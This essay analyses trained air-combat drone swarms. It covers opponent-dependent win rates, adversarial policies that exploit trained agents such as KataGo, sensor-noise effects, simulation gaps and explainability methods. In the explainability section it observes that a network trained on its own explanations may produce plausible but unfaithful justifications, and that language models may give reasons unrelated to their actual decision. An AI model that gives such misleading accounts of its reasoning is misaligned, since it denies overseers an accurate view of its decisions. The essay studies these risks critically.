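Not everyone who uses simulated opponents wants new tactics. Gorton and colleagues cite a study in which 25 pilots described what they wanted from simulated aircraft. For basic training, the pilots considered it essential that the aircraft always do the same thing in the same situation. For full missions, they wanted the aircraft to follow doctrine. Gorton and colleagues also suggest using learning agents to develop tactics, where freedom from existing doctrine is an advantage.

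A commander who has to authorize a swarm has reason to want both new tactics and familiar ones. New tactics might defeat an enemy who has prepared for the familiar ones, but familiar tactics are easier to predict. A pilot who recognizes a two-circle fight can say roughly where both aircraft will be several seconds later. To predict a tactic that no pilot has flown, the same pilot has to rely on simulated fights, which may reflect errors in the simulator. If Sun and colleagues are right that self-play can surpass experts, experts' forecasts become less useful as self-play improves. *A survey of air combat artificial intelligence* (2021), which Sun and Piao co-wrote, lists uncertainty, safety and interpretability among the field's open issues.

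The trade-off may be milder for a single aircraft, because Yang, Shan and Zhang's agent usually beat people while flying much as they do. Designers could accept a policy that stays close to human practice and still gain from its speed and precision. This option requires relevant human experience, and pilots, who have fought turning fights for more than a century, have almost none with fifty drones that choose their moves separately and win or lose together.

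## Can a commander predict what a trained swarm will do?

Almost no pilots can advise a commander on fighting as a swarm, so the commander has to forecast mainly from test battles, most of them simulated. The forecast depends on the real battle resembling the tests. But the enemy may fight differently, a lost drone or a noisy sensor may change what the rest of the swarm does, and real aircraft never fly exactly like simulated ones.

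### Strength depends on the opponent

Suppose that policy A beats policy B in 90 percent of fights, B beats C in 90 percent, and C beats A in 90 percent. If each policy fights the other two equally often, each wins half its fights overall, although no pairing is close to even.

The average also depends on which opponents the testers choose. A wins 82 percent of its fights if nine out of ten opponents are copies of B and the tenth is C, but 18 percent if nine are copies of C and the tenth is B. If the enemy learns that A is coming and sends C, A's chance of winning is 10 percent, whatever its test average was.

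If a commander picked one of the three policies at random before every fight, the swarm would win half the time against any of the three, assuming fights between identical policies are even. The method in Beihang University's 2021 patent computes a mix of this kind. The commander could then forecast the swarm's win rate over many fights, but not its tactics in the next one.

Real air combat programs also seem to counter one another. Feng, Chen and colleagues compared entries from China's first national contest for air combat programs and concluded that probably no strategy does well against every opponent (*Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven Integrating Design Methodology for Air Combat Strategy*, 2024). They work at the Institute of Automation, Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, and the simulation company Huaru. Their agent is the one that started training from expert-written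 strategies.

In the contest's simulator, each side has four drones and one aircraft that represents a crewed fighter, with twelve missiles among them. Both sides see the whole battlefield. A side loses if its crewed aircraft goes down or it runs out of missiles. If both sides have the same losses and number of missiles left, the one that held the center longer wins.

Feng and colleagues first wrote a program by hand, with adjustable parameters for its fighting style. A neural network learned to imitate that program and then trained with MAPPO against 12 of the contest's top 16 teams. The researchers report a win rate above 70 percent, but this is an average across the 12 teams, and the individual results vary widely.

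| Contest team | Hand-written program's win rate | Trained policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% |
| 2 | 72% | 53% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 41% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 94% | 100% |
| 7 | 56% | 100% |
| 8 | 28% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 4% | 60% |
| 12 | 36% | 21% |

The trained policy had an average win rate of 78 percent, compared with 62 percent for the hand-written program, but it did worse than that program against teams 2, 4, 9 and 12. It won at least 70 percent of its fights against only seven of the teams, and less than half against two. A commander who switched to the trained policy because of its higher average and then met an enemy like team 9 would win 67 percent of the time instead of every time.

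The same 12 teams served as both training and test opponents, so the results don't show how the policy would perform against unfamiliar opponents. Testing that would require leaving some teams out of training. Feng and colleagues trained one version against only 11 teams, but the win rate they report for it is its average against those 11. There is reason to expect a drop against new opponents, since researchers at Southeast University in Nanjing found that their own agents performed markedly worse against unfamiliar ones (*Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios*, 2025). Li, Liu and Gao likewise attributed one version's high win rate to overfitting.

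The opponent affects how a policy fights as well as whether it wins. Against strong, aggressive teams, the policy learned to have the crewed aircraft back away while fighting. Three drones drew off all the enemy's drones, so the crewed aircraft and the fourth drone could attack the enemy's crewed aircraft two against one. Someone who had watched the policy only against timid opponents might never have seen this tactic.

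Training against more opponents is the obvious remedy, but it takes longer. With 6 opponents, the policy's average win rate passed 70 percent after about 5,000 battles. With 11 or 12, it took about 50,000 battles to pass 60 percent, partly because the added opponents were stronger.

The policy also has to keep training against opponents it already beats, or it may lose the ability to beat them. Feng and colleagues therefore picked each opponent with a probability proportional to e⁻ˣ, where x is the current win rate against it. A team the policy always beats has a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.37, and one it beats 21 percent of the time has a weight of 0.81. The policy faces the hard opponent about twice as often but still trains against the easy one. An alternative formula, (1 − x)ᵖ, would drop the easy opponent altogether.

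### An enemy that looks for weaknesses

The policy trained against the contest teams' programs, which did not change during training. A real enemy would look for weaknesses in the swarm and change its tactics to exploit them. The swarm's overall strength is a poor guide to how many weaknesses an enemy will find.

Feng and colleagues trained separate policies, each against a single team. Teams 3 and 4 looked about equally capable on five measures, including coordination, defense and striking power. But the policy trained against team 3 earned a reward of about 100, compared with about 50 for the one trained against team 4, because it learned to exploit an obvious flaw in team 3's program.

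An adversarial policy is trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger of such policies in 2019 with simulated humanoid robots. One robot had learned to run past a blocker. A blocker that lay on the ground in strange positions stopped it more often than one that stood and tried to get in the way. The runner had never encountered such an opponent in training, and it fell over when it could have run past.

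Stronger agents were also vulnerable. In 2022, Tony Wang, Gleave and others trained adversaries against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The best adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at full strength, without playing Go well. An early adversary beat KataGo when it wasn't searching ahead, but lost easily to human amateurs. KataGo would easily have beaten the amateurs, so the three formed a cycle like the one between A, B and C.

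Go is a good test of whether more training fixes the problem, because the rules are simple and computers can play a huge number of games. Researchers trained KataGo against the adversaries they had found and also tried a different type of network. In results published in 2024, some of these defenses stopped the known adversaries, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended version. The opponent pool in the Tsinghua and Zhejiang chase experiment also only partly fixed the problem.

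How much of this applies to a swarm depends largely on the enemy's access to it. The Go researchers could play against an exact copy of the program as often as they liked. An enemy in wartime may see a swarm only a few times, through radar and cameras, and the owner can retrain it between battles. But drones crash, and enemies recover them. Also, once human experts had seen KataGo's weakness, they learned to exploit it without a computer's help, so a discovered weakness can spread quickly.

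Scripted swarms have this problem too. Feng and colleagues point out that opponents can find the weak points in an expert system's rules and exploit them repeatedly. But a programmer can rewrite a weak rule, whereas fixing a trained network usually takes more training, which may change its behavior in other situations, as it did against team 9.

A drone can also fail because it works badly with its own teammates. A program that looks for flaws in an opponent can try to make that opponent lose. But when the program plays a teammate, the easiest way to make its partner fail is to sabotage the shared task, and then neither learns anything. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) proposes to allow only behavior that would be the best choice with some possible partner. The program can then be a difficult teammate without sabotaging the task. The method improved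 robustness in several standard cooperative games, though these were not air battles.

A swarm's internal links are another target. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on attacks against the messages between agents and the procedures they use to reach agreement. A lone aircraft doesn't have these weak points. A swarm without communication avoids them too, but its drones know less about one another.

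*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) describes training drones to avoid collisions while an adversary supplies a share α of every command and the drone's own policy supplies the remaining 1 − α. Training with different values of α produces a set of policies, each suited to a different amount of interference. This gives the drones alternatives when one policy works poorly, but a commander then has to forecast which policy will be active as well as what it will do.

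### How small changes spread

Even if the enemy does exactly what the testers expected, two launches of the same swarm can go differently. One reason is that many trained policies choose actions at random, with probabilities set by the network. If fifty drones choose independently and each takes its most likely action 90 percent of the time, at least one will do something else in about 99.5 percent of steps (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

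Engineers can remove this randomness by having every drone take its most likely command. The policy then always gives the same output for the same input, but the input still varies because sensor readings contain errors. In the Institute of Automation's policy, six of the nineteen inputs describe the nearest enemy. If one enemy is 40.0 km away and another is 40.1 km away in a different direction, a range error of 200 meters can make the second look nearer. All six inputs then switch to that aircraft, and the drone can turn toward the wrong enemy.

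When one Blue aircraft turns, the enemy reacts. The other Blue aircraft then sees a different nearest enemy or a different incoming missile and changes course too, even though neither observes its teammate. The drones in Beihang's perimeter-defense study are linked more directly. Each drone observes all its teammates, so in a team of fifty, a swerve by one changes the inputs of the other 49.

If such differences grow by a constant factor, better sensors help little. For example, if the gap between the forecast and actual positions doubles every two seconds, an error of 1 meter becomes about 1 km after 20 seconds. Halving the initial error to 50 cm delays this by only two seconds. A forecast of individual flight paths would then be useful for only seconds. A real swarm is unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, since flight controllers correct some errors and drones that converge on one target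 may end up in the same place from different starting points.

Losing a drone is a larger disturbance. The two-level method from Beihang and the Beijing Institute of Technology assigns pursuers to targets one after another, so losing the first pursuer may change any later assignment. In the national contest, losing the crewed aircraft ends the fight, so a single hit can turn a likely victory into a defeat.

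Researchers often study errors in observations, errors in actions and changes in the environment separately, as the works cited in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrate. Evidence that a swarm can cope with noisy sensors therefore doesn't necessarily show that it can cope with losing a fifth of its drones.

A swarm's overall results can be much easier to predict than the moves of individual drones. If fifty drones each have a 90 percent chance of reaching their targets, and their failures are independent, between 41 and 49 will get through about 97 percent of the time. A commander can plan around that range without knowing which drones will fail.

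The drones may not fail independently, because drones that share one policy also share its mistakes. If an unfamiliar decoy or an odd pattern of jamming fools one of them, it may fool all fifty at once. In the extreme case, an average of 45 drones still get through, but the commander faces a 90 percent chance that all fifty do and a 10 percent chance that none does. Tests under familiar conditions could easily miss a shared mistake that appears only under unfamiliar ones.

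### From the simulator to the air

The simulation gap is the difference between the environment a policy trains in and the one it flies in. Tests with BVR Sim showed that even details such as how a missile steers can matter.

Delay also contributes to the gap. If a drone flying at 30 meters per second acts on data that are a tenth of a second old, it has moved 3 meters since the data were collected. That distance hardly matters at long range, but it would be half the width of the 6-meter-wide arena in the Tsinghua and Zhejiang chase. Adding realistic delays to the simulator helps if someone has measured them on the real aircraft.

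*Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), a review from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University, reports that most results are still laboratory demonstrations that have not been thoroughly checked in real flight. It also finds that some algorithms perform poorly under heavy electronic interference and in extreme weather, and that models transfer badly from one type of aircraft to another. The Flight Test Establishment has an interest in calling for more flight tests, but the published experiments support the review's description.

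In the best-known Chinese flight test of learned air combat, a short duel between two small drones, the AI outflew a person on the ground. Zhang and colleagues published the test in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* in February 2023. The AI ran on an onboard Nvidia Jetson TX2, a compact computer module, and made 1,000 decisions a second, according to the South China Morning Post.

The researchers said that the flight proved the engineering feasibility of the technology, which seems fair, because the policy worked in real air, against a real opponent and on a small onboard computer. But its data came from sensors on the aircraft "or from the ground", so the drone may have had help locating its opponent that it would lack in battle. One reported fight is also weak evidence of how often the AI would win, since even a policy that wins only half its fights has an even chance of winning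 any one of them.

The newspaper's account gives no minimum altitude, minimum separation or other safety limit for the test. The researchers acknowledged that engineers must take the cost and danger of a crash seriously, and using small drones with nobody aboard reduced both. In American tests of an AI-controlled F-16 in December 2022, a pilot aboard oversaw the AI. The enemies were computer-generated, so the F-16 couldn't collide with them, but the tests also couldn't show how two real aircraft would affect each other.

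Two of the Chinese researchers, Zhang Sheng and Huang Jiangtao, later took part in a more basic flight test, which involved one aircraft and no tactics. In *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle*, Quan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fly a fixed-wing scale model. The network turned the aircraft's flight state directly into commands for thrust and for the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. They tested the network in simulation and then in flight, and describe the results as preliminary evidence that the controller works and generalizes. They call lack of confidence in the "black box" network the main obstacle to practical use.

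Beihang has also flown learned behavior for several drones, in an indoor perimeter-defense test with two tiny quadrotors on each side. Fifty drones finding one another over a battlefield would differ from that test in nearly everything that could widen the gap between simulation and real flight: speed, weather, sensing, communication and the number of aircraft that can get in one another's way.

Engineers can close part of the gap between simulation and real flight with variable-stability aircraft, which use software to make one airframe handle like another. The review from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment gives the American X-62A, a modified F-16, as an example. Such an aircraft lets engineers test how a policy copes with handling it didn't train on, without building a new aircraft for each test. But these tests can't show how fifty drones will interact, and they don't help predict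 what the enemy will do, because the testers choose the opponent.

### Effects instead of maneuvers

One reasonable reply is that a commander needs to predict a swarm's effects, not its maneuvers. Commanders already send human pilots on missions without predicting every turn they will make.

A commander can easily forecast some of a swarm's effects even when its tactics are hard to predict. In the national contest, each team carries twelve missiles, so it can launch at most twelve, whatever its policy has learned. The two aircraft in the Institute of Automation's simulation can launch at most eight. If a swarm's drones each carry one small warhead and enough battery for twenty minutes, the commander knows the maximum number of explosions and roughly how long the danger will last.

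A commander can best predict a swarm's effects when the area is closed and contains only one class of target, which looks like nothing else there. For example, a swarm might defend a warship against incoming drones for ten minutes, far from shipping lanes and air routes. It may use a pincer, a wall or a formation no pilot has seen, and it may lose, but whatever it intercepts will almost certainly be a hostile drone, and debris will fall into the sea. In this case, opponent dependence, sensor noise and the simulation gap mostly affect whether the defense succeeds rather than whom it harms.

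Over land, small errors in choosing targets add up. Suppose that 96 drones each pick a vehicle to attack, and each has a 1 percent chance of picking a civilian one. On average, about one drone will make that mistake, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 62 percent. If the drones tend to make the same errors together, most launches will hit no civilian vehicles, but in a few launches many drones will attack them. A commander might judge these two risks very differently, and the 1 percent figure alone doesn't distinguish them.

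The enemy can also influence where the effects occur. A swarm trained with rewards for closing in on opponents will tend to follow an opponent that flees toward a village. The commander may not need to predict the swarm's exact path, but the general direction matters, and in this case the enemy chooses it. Forecasts also become less reliable over time. If an area has no civilians at launch, a commander can be much less sure that it will stay that way for ten hours than for ten minutes.

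The comparison with pilots has limits too. Fifty pilots seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, and a pilot who sees something they don't understand can break off or ask for instructions. A neural network produces an action for any input, however strange. The Institute of Automation's policy has no commands for asking a human or returning home. Designers could add them, but the policy would still have to recognize when to use them.

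A commander has to forecast the swarm's chance of success as well as the harm it may do. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the commander anticipates. A strike on a radar site that puts a few civilians at risk may be lawful if the swarm will probably destroy the radar, but unlawful if it will probably fail. Feng and colleagues' policy won from 21 to 100 percent of its fights, depending on the opponent. When results vary that much, a commander facing an unfamiliar enemy could know how much harm the swarm might do and still have little idea what military advantage to expect.

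## Can a commander understand why a trained swarm acts as it does?

A commander who faces an unfamiliar enemy can't rely on win rates alone. Knowing why the swarm acted as it did in tests would help, because the same reasons can apply in untested situations. Suppose an aircraft in the Institute of Automation's simulator turns around just short of the northern edge of the battlefield. It may be avoiding a missile, or it may be avoiding the edge, since the simulator removes any aircraft that touches it. The policy's inputs include the aircraft's own coordinates, so training could have produced either habit. Over real territory, an aircraft that had learned to avoid the edge might turn around at an arbitrary line on the map.

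Chinese researchers often call the neural network a "black box" and treat its opacity as an obstacle to military use. In *Breaking the black box*, Chen described this as a hurdle for both the American and Chinese militaries. According to the headline, Chinese scientists had solved the problem, but they were still creating the system the article describes.

### Which inputs mattered

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat*, want to help pilots understand the drones that fly with them. Most of the team works at Northwestern Polytechnical University. Their method has four steps:

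1. Infer the drone's intention from its flight path and find the key decision points.
2. Divide the credit for each key decision among the policy's inputs.
3. Rebuild the policy's set of inputs using the results.
4. Remove inputs in simulation to check that the explanation was right.

For the first step, Xiong and colleagues use a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that revises probabilities as new observations arrive. They distinguish ten maneuvers by changes in speed, heading and altitude. An aircraft that slows down and gains altitude on a steady heading, for example, is climbing. Maneuvers can then serve as evidence of intention. Suppose "attack" and "escape" start out equally likely, and escaping aircraft dive three times as often as attacking ones. A dive then raises the probability of "escape" to 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent.

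The second step uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the "members" are the policy's inputs:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and n is the number of inputs. The value v(S) is the policy's output, such as the probability that it turns away from the enemy, when it receives only the inputs in S. The formula is equivalent to adding the inputs to the set one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when input i is added.

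Suppose a policy has two inputs, the distance to the enemy and a missile warning. It turns away with probability 0.1 when it receives neither, 0.3 with distance alone, 0.5 with the warning alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Distance adds | Missile warning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Warning first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

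The two shares add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A pilot could read this as "it turned mostly because of the missile and partly because of the distance".

That reading leaves out how the inputs work together. Here are two other policies with exactly the same shares, 0.3 and 0.5:

| Policy | Neither | Distance alone | Warning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both inputs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
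| Either input is enough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the missile warning fails in battle, one of these policies turns away 10 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. A commander with only the Shapley values couldn't tell which policy was on board.

A neural network needs a number for every input, so to "remove" one, a program has to substitute another value, such as the input's average from past fights. The Institute of Automation's policy has one input for whether a missile is approaching and another for its distance. Replacing only one of them can produce a contradiction, such as no approaching missile but a missile distance of 5 km, and the network's response to it then affects the shares. Nineteen inputs also have 2¹⁹ (524,288) possible subsets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of them.

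The simulated removal of inputs is the best part of the study because it tests the explanation against the policy's behavior. Xiong and colleagues report that the policy with rebuilt inputs performed as well as the original. This is decent evidence about which inputs matter for fighting well overall, but weaker evidence about any single decision. It also doesn't check the inferred intentions. An aircraft may dive to escape or to gain speed for an attack, and the network may not represent either intention.

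An earlier paper from the same group, *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), makes more modest use of explanations. It estimates how important each decision was and what the drone intended, then uses the results to revise the reward and the training. Explanations used this way can be partly wrong and still be useful, since engineers can test whether the revised policy fights better.

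### Sentences from flight data

Pilots in a fight have little time to study probabilities, so *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior*, a paper from Southeast University and a national key laboratory in Nanjing, uses a neural network to describe the AI's behavior in plain sentences.

In *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios*, trained agents fought one-on-one dogfights without missiles. The researchers cut five-second segments from these fights and recorded each aircraft's position, speed, pitch and yaw every tenth of a second, about 600 numbers per segment. An expert system, a program of hand-written rules, labeled the segments with sentences. One network then learned to compress the flight data, and another learned to turn the compressed data into a sentence word by word.

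Because labeling was expensive, the researchers also rotated and shifted the recorded flight paths, which doesn't change the aircraft's relative positions. They used 80 percent of the resulting 10,500 samples for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. In the test, 96.84 percent of the sentences matched their labels exactly. The BLEU4 score, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words, was 0.9836 out of 1.

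Without the rotated and shifted paths, accuracy was only 34.4 percent. The network had evidently learned to link sentences to particular places in the sky, so it could misdescribe a familiar maneuver flown in another direction. The 96.84 percent accuracy may be somewhat too high because the paper describes splitting the data after the rotation, which could put altered copies of one segment in both the training and test sets.

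The more basic problem is that the expert system and the networks work only from flight paths, with no information from inside the policy. If a human pilot flew the same five seconds, the program would produce the same sentence. The high score therefore shows that one program can reproduce another's descriptions, not that they give the true cause. In one example, the description says that the aircraft turns right to find a good angle of attack. Anyone can check that it turned right, but the stated purpose comes from the people who wrote the rules.

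The network that writes the sentences learned only from fights among the trained agents, so it may do poorly when an opponent is unfamiliar, as the study's early agents did. Such an opponent could disrupt the tactics and the explanations at the same time. The pilot would still get a fluent sentence, because the network always picks the most probable next word. The researchers call for data from agents of varying ability and from all the relative positions two aircraft can take.

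### Attention weights

Another approach is to build the explanation into the policy. Lian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-UAV cooperative air combat decision-making method*, do this with attention, the learned weighting that Beihang's perimeter-defense study used to pick out relevant teammates. One of the researchers is affiliated with the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which designed China's J-20 stealth fighter.

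An attention network gives each nearby aircraft k a score sₖ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αₖ = e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. An observer can then see which aircraft the policy weighted most heavily just before it acted.

Lian and colleagues use attention in two places. In the network that evaluates the battle, it combines the aircraft's separate observations into one assessment. In the policy, it combines information about friendly and enemy aircraft with a memory of recent events. The policy's attention weights help produce the action, so they are closer to its cause than an explanation written by a separate program.

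But a weight alone doesn't show how much an aircraft influences the drone's decision, because the network multiplies it by a signal that represents that aircraft. An aircraft with a weight of 0.67 and a signal of 0.1 contributes 0.067, while one with a weight of 0.24 and a signal of 2 contributes 0.48, about seven times as much. Later layers can change both contributions. A large weight on an enemy also doesn't show whether the drone is attacking or fleeing, since it needs to track the enemy in either case.

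Lian and colleagues tested the method in a detailed air combat simulator and report strong coordination and interpretable motives. Coordination can be judged from the results, but there is no agreed measure of interpretability. A weight on a nearby threat looks sensible even if it had no effect on the drone's action. A better test would be to move the heavily weighted aircraft in the simulator and see whether the drone acts differently.

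### Copying the network into rules

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at CETC and Zhejiang University, went further and replaced the neural network with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, they trained a network through self-play and then trained the tree to imitate it.

The tree uses 16 features with plain meanings, such as the distance to the enemy aircraft and whether an enemy missile has turned on its own radar. Its output specifies one of five maneuvers, whether the aircraft's radar is on or off, and whether to launch. A reviewer can trace any launch back through the conditions that led to it.

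Both versions fought the same hand-written expert program. The network won 88 fights, drew 8 and lost 4, while the tree won 86, drew 5 and lost 9. With about a hundred fights each, these differences could easily be luck. At least in this duel, the tree's readable rules performed nearly as well as the network.

If the tree controls the aircraft, its rules cause the aircraft's actions. If the network is in control and the tree is used only to explain its actions, the explanation is wrong whenever the two would have acted differently. The win rates don't measure how often that happens, because two policies can win equally often with different moves.

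The tree's size could be a problem for a swarm. Ten levels of yes-or-no questions can lead to 1,024 endpoints, and every feature in this tree concerns a single enemy aircraft, its missile, or the drone itself. A swarm version would also need questions about teammates and many enemies, so a commander might be able to read each rule but not understand the tree as a whole.

A related Chinese study, *Optimizing air and missile defense strategies with explainable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Liu, Yang and Huang, 2025), covers defense against many targets arriving at once. Its model has an upper level that ranks the incoming targets and a lower level that decides how to intercept them. Liu, Yang and Huang added two established explanation methods, LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME slightly changes the inputs of one case and fits a simple model to the network's responses. Grad-CAM finds the parts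 of the input to which the chosen action is most sensitive.

The system did better than three other learning methods and three conventional optimization methods on interceptions, ammunition use and the timing of shots at high-value targets. It is one of the few designed to justify decisions to a commander's staff as well as to engineers or pilots. However, the researchers feed the explanations back into training. This could teach the network to produce sensible-looking explanations without improving its decisions, so someone would have to check the explanations with a method not used in training.

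### Adding a language model

Language models seem to offer an easier way, since they can write out reasons for their choices. In October 2024, the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University published a system that pairs a language model with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, the reinforcement-learning part analyzes the drone's sensor data. The system converts the results into words, the language model chooses an action, and software translates that choice into commands. One command makes a jammer create false targets on an enemy radar display.

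The system reportedly outperformed both pure reinforcement learning and skilled human operators. Investigators can later read the written description of the situation that the language model received, but it doesn't show how the model reached its decision, because the model is also a neural network. The model could write a reason after each decision, but that reason might not match the calculation behind it.

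Speed also limits how much anyone can read during a fight. The Decoder reports that the system adapts its attack up to ten times a second. At that rate, one drone would make 600 decisions a minute, and fifty would make 30,000.

Engineers at the Chengdu institute have since warned in a Chinese journal about language models that invent facts, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026). For example, a model asked for a foreign fighter's combat radius may give a precise but false number. An engineer can check that number against other sources, but a false explanation of why an aircraft turned is harder to catch because no reference book lists the true reason.

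Language models are sometimes added to multi-agent reinforcement learning to improve decisions rather than explain them. Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Hierarchical decision-making for UAVs’ game via LLM enhanced multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used one to help several drones cope with complex situations and make decisions together. A commander might not be able to follow those decisions even if they were good.

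### One aircraft or the whole team

The sentences and the decision tree concern one aircraft fighting one enemy. Even a correct explanation of each drone's actions may not show what the team is doing. In the Chinese air combat contest, three drones drew off the enemy's drones while the rest of the team attacked the enemy's crewed aircraft. A Shapley explanation of one of the three might be "it turned because an enemy was near", which doesn't mention that the drone was a decoy.

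The Institute of Automation's two aircraft are a more extreme case, because none of their nineteen inputs describes a teammate. Shapley values divide credit only among inputs, so the teammate could never receive any, even if the two had learned to fight together well. Their cooperation would be in the weights, and an explanation that covers only the inputs would make each aircraft appear to act alone.

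Researchers outside China have noticed the same gap. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that existing methods focus on single agents and fall short for groups. Its method shows the recent decisions of several agents with the inputs that influenced them. Boggess, Kraus and Feng, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that most methods for groups assume centralized control. Their method comes closer to what a commander would ask about a swarm, because it summarizes which tasks a team does, in what order, and which agents cooperate, even when each agent chooses its own actions.

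Shapley values can also divide credit among drones instead of inputs. Here v(S) is the team's chance of winning when only the drones in S take part. Fifty drones can form 2⁵⁰ possible teams, about a million billion, and each would need many simulated battles, so researchers would have to rely on a small sample of these teams. The result would show which drones mattered most to the victory, but not what plan, if any, they were carrying out.

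### Who has used the explanations, and when?

The Chinese studies test their explanations mostly on software. The Southeast University group compared sentences with labels, Xiong and colleagues removed inputs, and Wang and colleagues at CETC compared win rates. None of these tests measures whether a pilot or commander understands the aircraft better. The Southeast University group says it hasn't validated its approach in real-world conditions.

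*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a study in which explanations helped people correctly answer more questions about what a group of agents would do. The participants also rated the explanations highly, but their ratings are weaker evidence because people can like an explanation that misleads them. A military version could ask officers to predict a swarm's behavior in unfamiliar fights, with and without explanations. If the explanations made the officers more confident but no more accurate, the officers would be better off without them.

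The Southeast University program can write a sentence only after five seconds of flight, during which an aircraft at 180 meters per second covers 900 meters. Xiong and colleagues' method also starts from a stretch of flight path. Before authorizing a real attack, a commander could therefore see only explanations of earlier fights, most of them simulated. The decision tree is the exception, because an officer can read its rules before launch.

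Explanations of simulated fights can still be useful. If they showed that a swarm turned toward anything that moved fast, a commander could refuse to use it near a busy road. Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, reviewed explanation methods and adapted several to simulated air combat. They suggest using these methods to plan strategy and train military personnel, both of which leave time to study and question an explanation.

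The Swiss researchers, like their Chinese counterparts, start from the problem that a lack of explanations limits the use of MARL in sensitive military settings. SUPSI, the Swiss university where Selmonaj and Antonucci work, adds that interpretation is harder when one intelligent system manages a whole fleet. The problem thus comes from the training method and is not peculiar to Chinese research.

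### Are inventive tactics harder to explain?

Better explanation methods might not be enough if the most useful tactics are the hardest to understand. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Hill and Blair make this argument about AI that advises military commanders. Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer.

They argue that because self-play can find strategies no human taught, those strategies need not follow the principles and historical analogies that commanders use to judge a plan. The more creative a strategy is, the less a commander will understand it at first. If the system has to explain the strategy anyway, it may give a reassuring explanation that has little to do with its actual calculation, and in wartime nobody has time to check.

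Experts first took AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol for a mistake, but it helped the program win. Go players have since studied the move and can explain what it accomplished, so an inventive move can become understandable with time. The box riding in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment also surprised the designers, but it is easy to describe. Familiar tactics can come from a network that nobody can interpret. The agent that beat people in a simulated F-16 flew much as they do, but that didn't make its network any easier to interpret.

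New tactics therefore seem to delay understanding more than they prevent it. The delay may still cause trouble for a commander, who can't always wait for analysts to understand the swarm's tactics before deciding to launch. Engineers could keep a policy's tactics fixed for some months while people study them, but an enemy would have the same months to look for weaknesses.

Hill and Blair propose building trust without explanations. Several independently developed AI systems would examine the same problem, much as artillery crews check one another's firing data, and alert a human if they disagreed. This works less well for tactics than for artillery. Two good policies can disagree when going left and going right are equally good, and policies trained in the same simulator may share its errors and so agree on a bad choice.

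The other reply is that a commander doesn't need the full reasons for a swarm's actions, only readable commands that link the goal to the maneuvers. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also from Switzerland, describes a policy that gives each aircraft one of three commands: engage, attack or defend. A separately trained policy then carries out the command. The researchers argue that this structure supports explainable reasoning, and a commander could follow "two attack, one defends" more easily than the control movements of three aircraft.

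A human pilot who reports "defending" rarely adds why, but the pilot and commander both know what the word means from shared training. In the Swiss system, its meaning comes from a reward. The "defend" policy earns points for increasing its distance from the enemy and loses 0.5 points for every shot it fires and 5 for being shot down. It can still fire its cannon, and other things being equal, firing raises its expected reward whenever it cuts the chance of being shot down by more than 10 percentage points. A commander who reads "defend" on a screen therefore can't conclude that the aircraft will hold its fire. To ensure that it does, engineers would have to block the trigger outside the policy.

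## Can limits be placed on a trained swarm before launch?

Engineers can limit a trained swarm before launch, and some limits hold whatever the policy has learned. These are hard constraints, such as a lock on the trigger, which something outside the policy enforces. Training only encourages soft constraints, so the policy can still break them. The most reliable limits concern things a drone can measure about itself, such as its altitude or remaining battery, or things that need no measurement in flight, such as how many warheads it carries. Limits that depend on recognizing people are much less reliable, and published Chinese work on learned swarm combat appears mostly not to address them.

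### Penalties in the reward

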